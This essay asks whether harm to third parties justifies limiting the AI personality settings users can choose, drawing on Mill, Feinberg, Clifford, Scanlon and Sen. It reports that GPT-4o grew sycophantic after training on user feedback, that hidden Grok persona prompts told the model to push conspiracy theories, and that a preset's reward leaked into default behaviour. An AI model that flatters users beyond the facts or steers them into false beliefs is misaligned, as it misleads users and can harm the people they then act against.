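# Should harm to others limit the AI personalities that users may choose?

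## What users can change about an assistant and whom it can affect

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Developers train each assistant to have a characteristic manner, including how friendly it sounds, how freely it praises and how readily it agrees with users. Developers have recently begun letting users change part of this manner, for example by making the assistant warmer, blunter or more sarcastic than the standard version. A *personality setting* is any control that lets a user change how an assistant behaves towards them, whether it is a ready-made style, a control for a single trait, a written instruction or an invented character.

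A user's choice of personality, such as a sarcastic one, is mostly nobody else's business. But people also use assistants to write to others, judge them and decide how to treat them, so a setting can affect a *third party*, meaning anyone affected by a user's assistant who did not choose its settings. A *spillover* (economists say externality) is a good or bad effect of one person's choice on others. The question is when spillovers justify limiting the choice, and whether the developer or the state should set the limit. Harm that stays with the user raises the question of protecting adults from their own decisions, which needs separate arguments.

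### The controls on offer

ChatGPT has the most explicit menu. Under "Base style and tone", a user can keep the default or pick one of six presets. Its maker, OpenAI, describes Friendly as warm and chatty, Candid as direct and encouraging, and Cynical as sarcastic and dry. The other three are Professional, Quirky and Efficient. Users can also set four traits (warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists) to "more", "default" or "less". OpenAI announced the trait controls on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The technology broadcaster Komando (2026) still described the same menu in October 2026, in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*.

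These controls are meant to change an assistant's manner but not the substance of its replies. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down should make a reply more emotionally neutral without making it shorter or less complete. The company's sample replies for the presets follow the same idea. In one example, a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. The Efficient reply tells them they are "assuming intent from silence", the Friendly reply says they probably are but that this is no moral failing, and the Cynical reply jokes that people ignore their own laundry for longer. Each reply gives the same advice, that an hour's silence means very little. OpenAI chose these samples to advertise the feature, so they are evidence of what it intends, not of what ChatGPT reliably does. Still, none of the trait controls sets how much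 the assistant agrees with the user. The Candid preset comes closest to changing substance, since OpenAI promises that it will point out risks and gaps.

A written instruction can do more than the menu. Users can tell ChatGPT in their own words how to behave, and the instruction carries over to later conversations. *Memory*, the store of facts and preferences that an assistant keeps about a user, also carries over. Either can override a preset, so Komando advises readers who want blunt feedback to delete old instructions like "be encouraging". A user could also write an instruction asking the assistant to agree with them, within whatever limits the developer has trained into the model.

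Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is removing the styles menu along with the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", reusable instructions that the user switches on with a typed command. For example, a style named "concise pirate" becomes "/concise-pirate-style". Users can also write instructions for the whole account or, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains, for a single project.

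Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users in March and in August added a list of remembered topics that users can edit, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that Claude leaves religion, politics and health out of memory unless the user opts in. That default matters because an assistant that knows someone's politics can cater to them. Anthropic evidently saw some danger of this kind, since it tested whether memory would make Claude more sycophantic before an earlier upgrade, as Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reported.

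Google offers "Gems", which *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* describes as customised versions of its Gemini assistant. A user names a Gem, writes its instructions and can then share it with other people. Gemini can also draw on a user's photos, searches and YouTube account if the user connects them through a feature called Personal Intelligence. In Workspace, Google's office software, users write a separate set of lasting instructions, which Google extended in September to Gmail, Slides, Sheets, Drive and Chat (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). One sample instruction in Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* asks for a "professional but enthusiastic tone" in a document. A tone instruction in Workspace therefore shapes text that colleagues and customers will read. By contrast, OpenAI says that when a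 ChatGPT user asks for an email or a post, the draft follows the request and its context, and not necessarily the preset personality the user has chosen.

Users of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, can write custom instructions or choose ready-made Formal, Socratic and Concise versions, which LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update* reported when xAI introduced them. They can also switch between personas and animated "companions", each with its own voice and what eWeek's *Grok Cheat Sheet* calls "gamified relationship mechanics". Grok's website at one point exposed the hidden instructions behind these characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found one that told the model to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret cabal runs the world. When Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok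 in January, the modes it examined included a "Conspiracy Mode". A user who picks a persona like that changes what the assistant argues for as well as its tone.

Character.AI built its service on characters that users make. The company's guide for creators, *Character Book*, describes a quick mode that takes under a minute and an advanced mode with finer controls, and notes that every character on the home page was made with the tools available to users. Someone who opens one of those characters, or a shared Gem, is choosing a personality that a stranger may have written. A user's choice can therefore range from making an assistant slightly warmer to adopting an entire character that someone else created.

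### Warmth, agreeableness and sycophancy

People who complain that an assistant is "too nice" may mean any of several things. Suppose a user's flatmate forgot to buy milk again, so the user told her they would no longer share groceries. The user asks an assistant whether that was fair. A warm reply might be, "That sounds wearing, and I'm sorry. Forgotten milk seems a small thing to end the arrangement over, though. Did you ask her what happened?" A cooler reply might be, "Yes. You can stop sharing groceries whenever you like." A third might be, "You were completely right, and far more patient than most people would be. She obviously doesn't respect you."

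*Warmth* is friendliness of tone. The reply that asks what happened is very warm, though it doesn't take the user's side. *Agreeableness* is how readily an assistant endorses the user's views and actions. The cool reply endorses what the user did without being friendly, which is fine because users are often right, and an assistant that could never say so would be useless. *Sycophancy* is agreement or praise beyond what the facts or the user's conduct warrant. The reply that praises the user's patience and agrees that she doesn't respect them is sycophantic, because nothing in the message shows unusual patience and forgetting milk is poor evidence of disrespect. It would be just as sycophantic without the friendliness ("Correct. She does not respect you.").

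Under these definitions, a rule can forbid sycophancy without forbidding friendliness. The definitions don't establish whether making a model warmer also makes it agree more, but researchers have tested this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant agreeing too much began in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, hoping to make its personality feel more intuitive. Within days users were posting examples of absurd flattery. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, describes a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied "That's incredibly powerful" and encouraged them further. The writer Tim Urban pasted in chapters of a manuscript and said he felt like Mark Twain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new personality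 "too sycophant-y and annoying", and on 29 April he announced that the company had withdrawn the update for all free users and would do the same for paying users.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company trains its models partly on users' reactions, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. In this update it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, and the model drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to praise for a manuscript, discover weeks later, if ever, that the praise was worthless, and never go back to change the rating. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, similarly guessed at the time that testers prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies side by side,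 but that flattery becomes unbearable when it is in every reply.

The behaviour also broke OpenAI's own rules. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already said that the assistant exists to help users, not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time".

To reduce the flattery, OpenAI said it would change the model's training and standing instructions, do more testing with users before release, and broaden its evaluations. It also promised a choice of several personalities, arguing that no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week and that users should have more control over its behaviour "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". Demand for this choice grew that summer, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI added the Professional, Candid and Quirky presets in November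 2025 and the trait controls a month later. Engadget thought the complaints had likely led to the trait controls.

Having 500 million users is a good reason to let people choose an assistant's manner, but a much weaker reason to let them choose whether it tells them they are God. One person wants jokes and another wants bullet points because their tastes differ, but whether someone is a prophet does not depend on what they like to hear. The menus OpenAI later built roughly fit this distinction, since they mainly offer choices of tone. The instruction box is, by design, not limited in this way, and anyone who missed the flattery could at least use it to ask for it back.

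### Defaults and settings

The April 2025 personality of GPT-4o was a *default*, the behaviour that a developer picks for everyone who changes nothing. OpenAI could withdraw it without overruling any user's choice, and did not need to argue that it harmed others. Removing a setting that users pick for themselves requires a different justification, because it takes something away from people who asked for it. The GPT-4o episode is therefore good evidence that an assistant can go badly wrong by agreeing too much, but only indirect evidence for restricting what users may select.

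Defaults probably also affect more people than users' own choices do. Komando writes that almost nobody she knows has adjusted ChatGPT's controls, which is anecdotal but believable.

Training a model for an optional setting can also change its default behaviour. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to an optional preset called Nerdy. Training for that preset used a reward, a score that training pushes a model to raise. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than replies to the same problem that did not. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were switched on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses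 and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins; the remaining third appeared in replies to users who had not selected the preset. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026.

The goblins hurt no one, but the mechanism isn't specific to them. Rewarding a model for an optional, very agreeable personality could in principle make everyone's assistant a little more agreeable. Offering that preset would then affect third parties, the users who never chose a personality, even if no one who picked it did anything wrong.

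### Three routes to other people

An assistant's personality affects other people most directly through output aimed at them. A customer whose lunch came late asks an assistant, which he has instructed to be savage, for a review of the café. The review names the waitress, and she reads it. A harassing message to a former partner works the same way. Written instructions matter more here than presets, at least on ChatGPT, where presets are not supposed to affect the tone of drafts. Grok's output can go straight to the public because xAI has built Grok into the social network X. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* adds a case in which the character itself is the problem, where a chatbot imitates a living person and that person's reputation may suffer when listeners mistake the chatbot's words for theirs. In all these cases, the injured person can point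 to a specific text.

*Mediated harm* reaches a third party only through what the user comes to believe or do. In the flatmate example, the user reads that she obviously doesn't respect them, believes it, and stops speaking to her. The assistant wrote nothing to her, and she may never learn that it was involved. The Future of Privacy Forum says that assistants that adapt to their users may validate a person's views and so encourage acts that harm that person or others, but it doesn't estimate the size of this risk. Mediated harm is also harder to attribute to a setting, since the user could have ignored the advice and might have fallen out with the flatmate anyway.

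Finally, effects too small to notice in any one conversation can add up across many users. Suppose a town is debating a bus lane, and thousands of residents ask their assistants about it. If each assistant leans slightly towards what its user already thinks, residents arrive at the public meeting a little more certain of their views, and a compromise that might have passed fails. The people who would have used the bus lane are worse off, but they can't hold any one user or assistant responsible, because no single conversation did noticeable harm.

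Rare effects can also add up. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in 2025. If, as an illustration, an assistant's manner led one in 100,000 of them to treat somebody worse in a given week, 5,000 people would be affected that week. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers would not detect an effect that rare. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If an assistant talked one user in 100,000 out of sending a cruel message each week, 5,000 fewer people a week would receive one.

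## When a private choice of assistant counts as harm to others

Almost anything a person does affects somebody else, so an effect on others can't by itself justify taking a personality setting away. We need some way to tell the effects that count as harm from those that other people must put up with. This is easy when an assistant writes a threat to a user's former partner, because the threat itself wrongs her. Harm is harder to judge when it comes about through the user's later actions. The assistant has spoken only to its user, who wanted to hear what it said, and whatever happens next is the user's doing.

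### Mill and the angry crowd

The classic answer is the *harm principle*, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may compel an adult only "to prevent harm to others". Others may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him. Harm is necessary to justify interference, but it isn't sufficient. A candidate who comes top in a competitive exam leaves the losers worse off, but Mill thought nobody should stop her, since society gains from letting people compete.

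Mill's protected area includes opinions, feelings and tastes, and a choice of assistant seems to belong there. But he saw that whatever affects a person may affect others through that person, so he looked for a specific duty that someone had broken, or a definite risk of damage. If a man spends his wages on drink and can't feed his children, society may punish him for failing his children, though not for drinking. A father who spends every evening with an adoring companion character wrongs his children by neglecting them, and would wrong them just as much if he spent the evenings on chess. Where a person breaks no specific duty and hurts no other identifiable person, Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

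Mill also considered speech that leads other people to do harm. He thought a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone for saying the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. He doesn't explain why the crowd makes a difference, but presumably it is because the listeners are already angry, the man they blame is nearby, and nobody has time to answer the charge before they act.

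An agreeable assistant can resemble either the newspaper or the speaker outside the corn-dealer's house. Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit. The tenant has told his assistant always to take his side, and he asks it whether landlords are parasites. It says yes. He may be wrong to believe it, but he is at home, he can read other views tomorrow, and no particular landlord is in danger. Now suppose he types that he is standing outside his landlord's house and has had enough, and the assistant tells him the man deserves whatever he gets. This is much closer to the speech outside the corn-dealer's house. The tenant is probably less dangerous without a crowd to egg him on, but someone in a crowd might object, whereas he has told his assistant to take his side.

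Both replies came from the same instruction, which the tenant may have written months earlier in a good mood. So we can't use the corn-dealer example to condemn or clear the setting as a whole. Mill would have punished the speech outside the dealer's house but allowed the same opinion in print. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that agrees with its user about landlords in general but stops agreeing when the user is outside one landlord's door. Riley's (2005) reading of Mill supports this approach, because it lets society regulate expression but never completely ban a type that a person can consume without direct and immediate harm to others. Most people could presumably use a very agreeable assistant without hurting anyone, so Mill's principle would allow exceptions to the setting but not a complete ban.

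### Harm, offence and dislike

Mill did not define "harm" precisely. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg did in *Harm to Others* (1984), and much later writing follows him. Feinberg defines an interest as something in which a person has a stake, such as health, income or reputation. In his view, one person harms another, in the sense that can justify a law, by setting back one of their interests in a way that also wrongs them.

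Much of what people object to in other people's assistants isn't harm by this definition. A woman may find it pathetic that her brother's assistant calls him "champ", but that doesn't make her life worse. She has what economists call a *nosy preference*, a preference about how someone else runs their own affairs. Mill didn't count such distress as harm to be weighed against the brother's pleasure. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that Mill thought the weighing should start only after someone had shown that the conduct was harmful.

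Offence is more than dislike. Suppose train passengers have to listen to a stranger's animated companion flirting with him at full volume. Feinberg (1985) accepted in *Offense to others* that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition. But a relevant reason may still be weak, and here it supports asking the man to wear headphones, not removing the companion from his phone.

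Feinberg counts a loss as harm only if it also wrongs somebody, which excludes some real losses. In the earlier example, an assistant told a user that a forgetful flatmate obviously didn't respect them. If the user stops sharing groceries and lets the friendship lapse, the flatmate has lost something valuable because of bad advice. But nobody has a right to another person's friendship, and people may end one for poor reasons, so she has not suffered a harm that could justify a law. She would suffer such a harm if the user lied about her to the landlord or threw her belongings into the street. Evidence that agreeable assistants make people colder to each other would therefore matter morally, but it would not by itself show that anyone had been harmed in Feinberg's sense.

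In an earlier paper, Feinberg wrote that bad luck or a natural event can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. Applied to AI, this means that if the flatmate loses her home because of an assistant's reply, a complaint under the harm principle has to identify a person who acted wrongly, and calling the assistant harmful doesn't do that. The person might be the user who told the lie, or a developer who carelessly sold an assistant that encourages lies.

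### Risks, and harms that only add up

Most settings create no more than a risk of harm. Feinberg held that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before a legislator may act. The legislator must also consider how valuable the risky activity is, which is why states allow driving although it kills people. Mill made a similar point about poisons. The state could ban them if people bought them only to commit murder, but they also have useful purposes, so he preferred labels and a register of buyers.

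Feinberg called a harm *accumulative* if many people's actions together cause it and no single person's action would be enough. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters* (1995), gives the example of car exhaust. No one car emits enough to hurt anybody, but the traffic as a whole makes the air unhealthy. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe a similar process for assistants. A personalised model reinforces a user's biases, so that user misunderstands the world a little. If this happens to enough users, society polarises. Kirk and colleagues list this as a possible risk and don't estimate how probable or severe it is. They also list user autonomy as a benefit, since control over a model can make people feel that the technology is theirs.

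A driver who says that her own car makes no difference is sometimes mistaken. In the bus-lane debate, suppose the compromise fails once 300 residents oppose it. A resident whose assistant has hardened her view could be the 300th, so she has a small chance of causing the whole loss. This argument is weaker where a harm grows smoothly, without a tipping point, and philosophers disagree about what any one contributor to such a harm has done wrong.

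The comparison with exhaust has a more serious weakness. Exhaust damages lungs whatever anybody decides, but hardened opinions defeat a bus lane only through the decisions of residents, each of whom has every right to oppose it, so it's hard to say who has wronged the passengers. Kernohan concludes that pollution rules should aim to protect people's interests, because rights are an inadequate basis for them. Applied to opinions, his approach would give the passengers a claim, but it would also let a government limit whatever made voters too sure of themselves, which is a frightening power. A developer can respond with much less danger by making the default assistant slightly less agreeable. This doesn't require identifying a wrongdoer, and users who want more agreement can still ask for it.

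### Clifford against private belief

The argument so far has assumed that what users come to believe is their own business until they act on it. The mathematician W. K. Clifford denied this in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner who doubts that an old emigrant ship is safe. Because an overhaul would be expensive, the owner talks himself out of his doubts, reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect so many families. He sincerely believes the ship is sound when it sails, and he collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

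Clifford extended this verdict to every belief of every person, including villagers talking in an alehouse. He argued that a belief that leads to no action today is still stored to guide later action, that it makes similar beliefs easier to accept, and that people pass their beliefs on. He concluded that "no one man's belief is in any case a private matter", and compared believing for comfort to risking a plague on one's neighbours for the sake of a sweet fruit.

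A modern shipowner could use an assistant to help quiet his doubts. He might tell it in January to be encouraging, and when he mentions his doubts about the ship in March, it might tell him how many voyages she has survived. Clifford cared about how a person comes to hold a belief. On his view, choosing an assistant that always agrees is worse than a single lapse, because the user decides how to treat his doubts before they arise.

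Clifford also thought that people who want comforting beliefs make their neighbours "ready to deceive" them. This was a guess about character in 1877, but it fits the GPT-4o update, in which users' ratings pushed the model towards flattery, even for people who had never rewarded it.

Still, Clifford's argument would justify too much if it were used to defend coercion. If every belief affects others enough to be their business, then so does every novel, friendship and sermon, and the harm principle protects nothing. Clifford didn't propose coercion. He was writing about what people owe one another, which includes many things, such as gratitude, that nobody may extract by force. He also thought that beliefs become trustworthy only through free questioning, and he condemned anyone who hampers the inquiries of others. The shipowner's passengers needed an inspection more than they needed him to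 have better beliefs, and Clifford granted that a man who is certain his ship is sound can still have it examined. A law that requires inspections protects passengers without regulating what shipowners believe.

Clifford's argument therefore gives users a good reason not to choose a flattering assistant, especially when other people depend on their judgement, but it doesn't by itself give others a reason to forbid that choice.

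### Scanlon's Millian Principle

In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to turn Mill's defence of speech into an exact rule, which he called the *Millian Principle*. It concerns the reasons a government may give for restricting speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that the principle limits the laws a state may make and doesn't give individuals a right to say particular things.

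1. A state's authority extends only as far as citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. Autonomous people judge for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they couldn't hand those judgements over to the state.
3. A state that bans speech because listeners might be persuaded by it takes over those judgements.
4. So a state may not justify a restriction by pointing out that listeners would come to hold false beliefs. Nor may it point to the harm that listeners would go on to do, if the speech contributed only by convincing them that the act was worth doing.

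According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scanlon holds that orders, threats, rewards and new tools change what reasons a person has, while persuasion helps the person see reasons that were already there. On this view, a state may punish someone who threatens a man into robbing a bank or gives him the means to do it, but not someone who merely convinces him that robbery pays. The notes then raise the question of whether the adviser is less responsible than the getaway driver. It's a good question, because the robbery might not have happened without the adviser.

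Under the 1972 principle, harm that users do to others because an assistant agreed with them almost never counts. When the user lies to the landlord about her flatmate, the sycophantic reply contributed only by persuading her that the flatmate deserved it. If the assistant had also drafted a convincing false complaint, it would have supplied a means of doing the harm, and the principle would no longer apply.

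Cohen-Almagor (2019) reports in *Racism and hate speech* that Scanlon tested his 1972 principle on several cases and found that it ruled out too many good reasons for restricting speech. By 1979, in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, Scanlon was instead weighing the interests of speakers, listeners and bystanders. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his original appeal to autonomy "implausibly broad" and gives the example of false advertising. If a company claims that its tonic cures cancer, the harm arises because buyers believe the claim, so under the 1972 principle the state could not count that harm as a reason for restricting the advertisement. Scanlon now thinks that a state may ban such an advertisement if the ban doesn't threaten people's interests in speaking and hearing, and that the ban may even serve those interests.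 He keeps the old rule for political speech, because people have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government that could ban false political beliefs would threaten that interest.

Cohen-Almagor, who wants more protection for the targets of hate speech, complains that Scanlon plays down what speech does to them. Even if he is wrong, the tonic example seems decisive against the original principle, because a rule that won't let a state count the death of someone who believed a false label is too strict. Mediated harm can therefore count, but it counts least when the conversation is about politics, so the bus-lane debate is one of the weakest cases for interference.

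### Whether the principle protects a personality setting

Someone who accepts the Millian Principle might still doubt that it protects an agreeable assistant. Scanlon wanted to protect people who hear a case and judge it for themselves. A user who has told the assistant in advance to agree hasn't heard a case, because the instruction fixed the verdict before there was any evidence.

Defenders of the setting can reply that people often choose biased sources. They buy newspapers that share their politics and ring the friend who always takes their side. They are no less responsible for what they believe afterwards, and arguably more, since they know which way the friend leans and can allow for it. This argument is strong when the user remembers the instruction and understands what it does, but weaker when someone wrote "be supportive" a year ago and now reads each answer as an independent opinion.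 Occasionally reminding such users that the instruction is switched on would make the argument much stronger. The user's consent doesn't bind the flatmate, but the principle also protects a persuasive pamphlet even though the people it eventually hurts never consented to it.

Scanlon explains that his 1972 account of free speech was about the autonomy of audiences, not of speakers. This also answers a possible objection that freedom of speech protects only people with something to say, and that a program that produces agreement on request has nothing to say and no interest in being heard. A reader's interest in an anonymous pamphlet doesn't depend on finding the author. There are also often human speakers involved, such as the stranger who wrote a character, or the user when the assistant is helping them put their own view into words.

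This reply answers the objection to Scanlon's 1972 principle. In his later work, however, Scanlon weighs interests, and an assistant that has no interest of its own adds nothing to the speaker's side. The developer has an interest, but it is partly commercial. Mill thought that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. He hesitated only over advisers who make a living by encouraging what society considers an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling-house. He gave arguments on both sides and declined to decide. A company that earns more when flattered users come back is in a similar position, although a subscription to an assistant pays for a great deal besides flattery.

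The most serious objection is that flattery may bypass the reasoning that the principle protects. If an assistant tells a user "She forgot the milk three times after promising to buy it", the user has a reason to be annoyed and can check it. Hearing "You have been more patient than most people would be" gives the user a pleasant feeling and the impression that a fair observer agrees. If that impression is false and the user is persuaded by the feeling, they haven't weighed reasons in the way that justifies giving persuasion special protection.

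But human persuasion is full of flattery. Politicians tell audiences that they are hard-working and sensible, and barristers do the same to juries. If speech lost its protection whenever it appealed partly to feelings, little speech would remain protected, and some official would have to decide which feelings were legitimate. People can also spot flattery, as ChatGPT users showed when they mocked GPT-4o's within days of the update.

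But they were mocking its most absurd replies, and mild flattery is harder to notice. The comparison with advertising helps because it doesn't require separating reason from feeling. Two presets could give identical, excessively agreeable replies, with one called "Always on your side" and the other "Honest feedback". Users of the first would know what they were getting, but users of the second would be misled, much like buyers of the tonic. Barring the developer from using the second name wouldn't stop anyone who wants agreement from getting it. The objection is therefore strong against hidden sycophancy but weak against agreement that users knowingly choose. It hardly applies to warmth, since a friendly tone can accompany an honest answer.

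### When mediated harm should count

If Scanlon was right to abandon the filter, someone has to weigh mediated harm case by case. Four considerations matter most when someone's rights are clearly at stake.

The first is likelihood, meaning how much harm the setting adds to what would have happened anyway. Suppose that 20 out of every 10,000 angry users send somebody a threat after talking to a standard assistant, and 26 do so after talking to a very agreeable one. The setting accounts for only six of the 26 threats. A ban would prevent those six but take the setting away from 9,974 people who used it while angry and threatened nobody. If the agreeable assistant calmed enough people down, the difference could be zero or negative, and this ground for a ban would disappear.

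Whether six in 10,000 is a lot depends on how severe the harm is. A ban would be absurd if the six users sent rude messages, but it might be reasonable, at least for conversations with angry users, if they attacked someone. Severity also depends on whether the victim can recover. A user can apologise for an unfair accusation, but the person accused may already have lost a job.

A harm also counts more against someone who could have foreseen it. A user who asks for a warmer tone can't predict a quarrel months later. A developer can't predict that quarrel either, but it can test how its model answers thousands of invented angry users, and may learn that a few real users will probably act on such answers. So a developer can be careless about a risk that no individual user had reason to consider. Once a user names a person and describes a plan to harm them, the harm is foreseeable in that conversation,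 whatever the user's reason for choosing the setting.

Finally, users are responsible for their own acts. If an assistant tells an adult that he is right and he then assaults someone, he has committed the assault, and the law can punish him without restricting anybody else's assistant. This is a strong reason to prefer punishing acts to restricting settings, though other people can share the responsibility, as the getaway driver does. How much responsibility a user bears also depends on how well he can reflect. Mill thought a passer-by should only warn someone who wants to cross a bridge that might be dangerous, unless that person is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. A user in a similar state is less able to discount what an agreeable assistant tells him, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever could have made it less agreeable.

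If only some users pose a danger, a restriction can apply only to them. Mill would have left most drinkers alone, but he was willing to penalise a man with a record of drunken violence for getting drunk again. Similarly, someone who has used the instruction "always take my side" to work himself up to harassing a neighbour could be barred from using it while others remain free to do so.

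## The liberal paradox applied to personality settings

The harm principle reserves part of each person's life for that person's own decisions. Economists more often start from the *Pareto principle*, under which society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the Indian economist Amartya Sen proved that this principle can conflict with even a tiny amount of protected choice, although it applies only when everyone agrees. The conflict, known as the liberal paradox, arises when people have preferences about each other's private affairs, which could include their AI assistants.

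### Sen's theorem

Sen began with choices that belong to one person. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people prefer white. A majority "nosey enough" to care whether you sleep on your back or your belly should not get its way either. He then asked whether any rule for turning people's preferences into social decisions could respect such choices. Each option is a complete description of society, including the colour of everyone's walls, and the rule must meet three conditions.

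1. *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule must work however people rank the options.
2. *The Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers one option to another, society never chooses the second while the first is available.
3. *Minimal liberty.* At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of options. This means that whichever of the pair they prefer, society never chooses the other while the preferred one is available.

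The third condition involves two people because a dictatorship could satisfy a version that involved only one. Sen proved that no rule meets all three conditions.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that Britain long treated as obscene. Kotaro Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) sets out the rankings of the two characters, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, as an education. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

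Whether Prude reads a book is his own business, so society must follow his preference and rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". For the same reason, it must follow Lewd's preference and rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so under the Pareto principle society must rank them that way too. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option society picks, one of these conditions ranks another option above it.

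Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), restated the proof with four options, which shows that the paradox doesn't depend on there being only one book. Person A is decisive between X and Y, and person B between Z and W. A ranks the options W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X, so W ranks above X. A's right puts X above Y. Both prefer Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z. B's right then puts Z above W, which makes the ranking circular. The rule has to work for every possible set of preferences, so one set for which it fails is enough to prove the theorem. The proof doesn't show how often people have such preferences.

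### Two neighbours and their assistants

Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours, and each can set their own assistant to agreeable (G) or candid (C). Each enjoys being agreed with, but finds the other unbearable after the other has spent an evening with an agreeable assistant. In the table, Ann's setting comes first, so GC means Ann's assistant is agreeable and Ben's is candid.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
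| Best | GC | CG |
| Second | CC | CC |
| Third | GG | GG |
| Worst | CG | GC |

Ann prefers an agreeable assistant for herself, whichever kind Ben has, so she ranks GC above CC and GG above CG. But she cares more that Ben's is candid, and would give up her own agreeable assistant for that. Ben likewise prefers an agreeable assistant for himself but cares more that Ann's is candid.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have the right to choose their own setting. GG and GC differ only in Ben's assistant, and he prefers GG, so his right puts GG above GC. GC and CC differ only in Ann's assistant, and she prefers GC, so her right puts GC above CC. But both of them prefer CC to GG, so the ranking is circular. Choosing the remaining option, CG, doesn't solve the problem, because Ann has the right to change it to GG and would do so.

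If we leave them alone, both choose G, because G is better for each of them whatever the other does. The result is GG, though both prefer CC. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another available one.

Imposing candid assistants on them both would be hard to justify, even though both would welcome the result. So far in the example, each objects to the other's assistant only because it makes a neighbour annoying. A society that overrode private choices for that reason would also have to make Prude read the book.

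### Rights that clash without the Pareto principle

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights of Sen's kind can contradict one another even without the Pareto principle. As Suzumura explains, Gibbard thought it arbitrary to make someone decisive over a single pair of options. If Ann may choose her setting when Ben's is candid, she should also be able to choose it when his is agreeable, and Ben should have the same right.

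Suppose Ann now wants the same setting as Ben, so that they can compare advice, while Ben wants a different one, so that they get a second opinion. Both start with the agreeable setting.

- At GG, Ben wants to differ, so his right puts GC above GG.
- At GC, Ann wants to match him, so her right puts CC above GC.
- At CC, Ben wants to differ again, so his right puts CG above CC.
- At CG, Ann wants to match him again, so her right puts GG above CG.

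Each of the four options violates somebody's right, although neither neighbour has stopped the other from doing anything.

Gibbard repaired the right by protecting only *unconditional* preferences, those a person holds whatever others do. Ann and Ben have none in this version, since each one's choice depends on the other's setting, so the circle disappears. In the earlier version both wanted G unconditionally, so the repaired right still protects those preferences and conflicts with their shared preference for CC. Gibbard proved that no rule that accepts all possible preferences can satisfy both his weaker right and the Pareto principle.

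### Leaving nosy preferences out of the count

Sen responded by limiting the Pareto principle. He distinguished what people prefer from what they want society to count, and suggested that people who value liberty might not want all their preferences counted. Suzumura turned this into an exact procedure in which everyone keeps their preferences about their own protected choices. A person who is "liberal", in Suzumura's sense, withdraws any other preference that is incompatible with those.

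The neighbours' protected preferences rank GG above both GC and CG, and both of those above CC. Ann's preference for CC over GG conflicts with that order. If she is liberal, she still has the preference and may complain about Ben to her friends, but she doesn't ask society to act on it. Society then no longer has a unanimous preference for CC to act on, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply and the result is GG. Only one neighbour needs to be liberal for this to happen, because one person can break unanimity.

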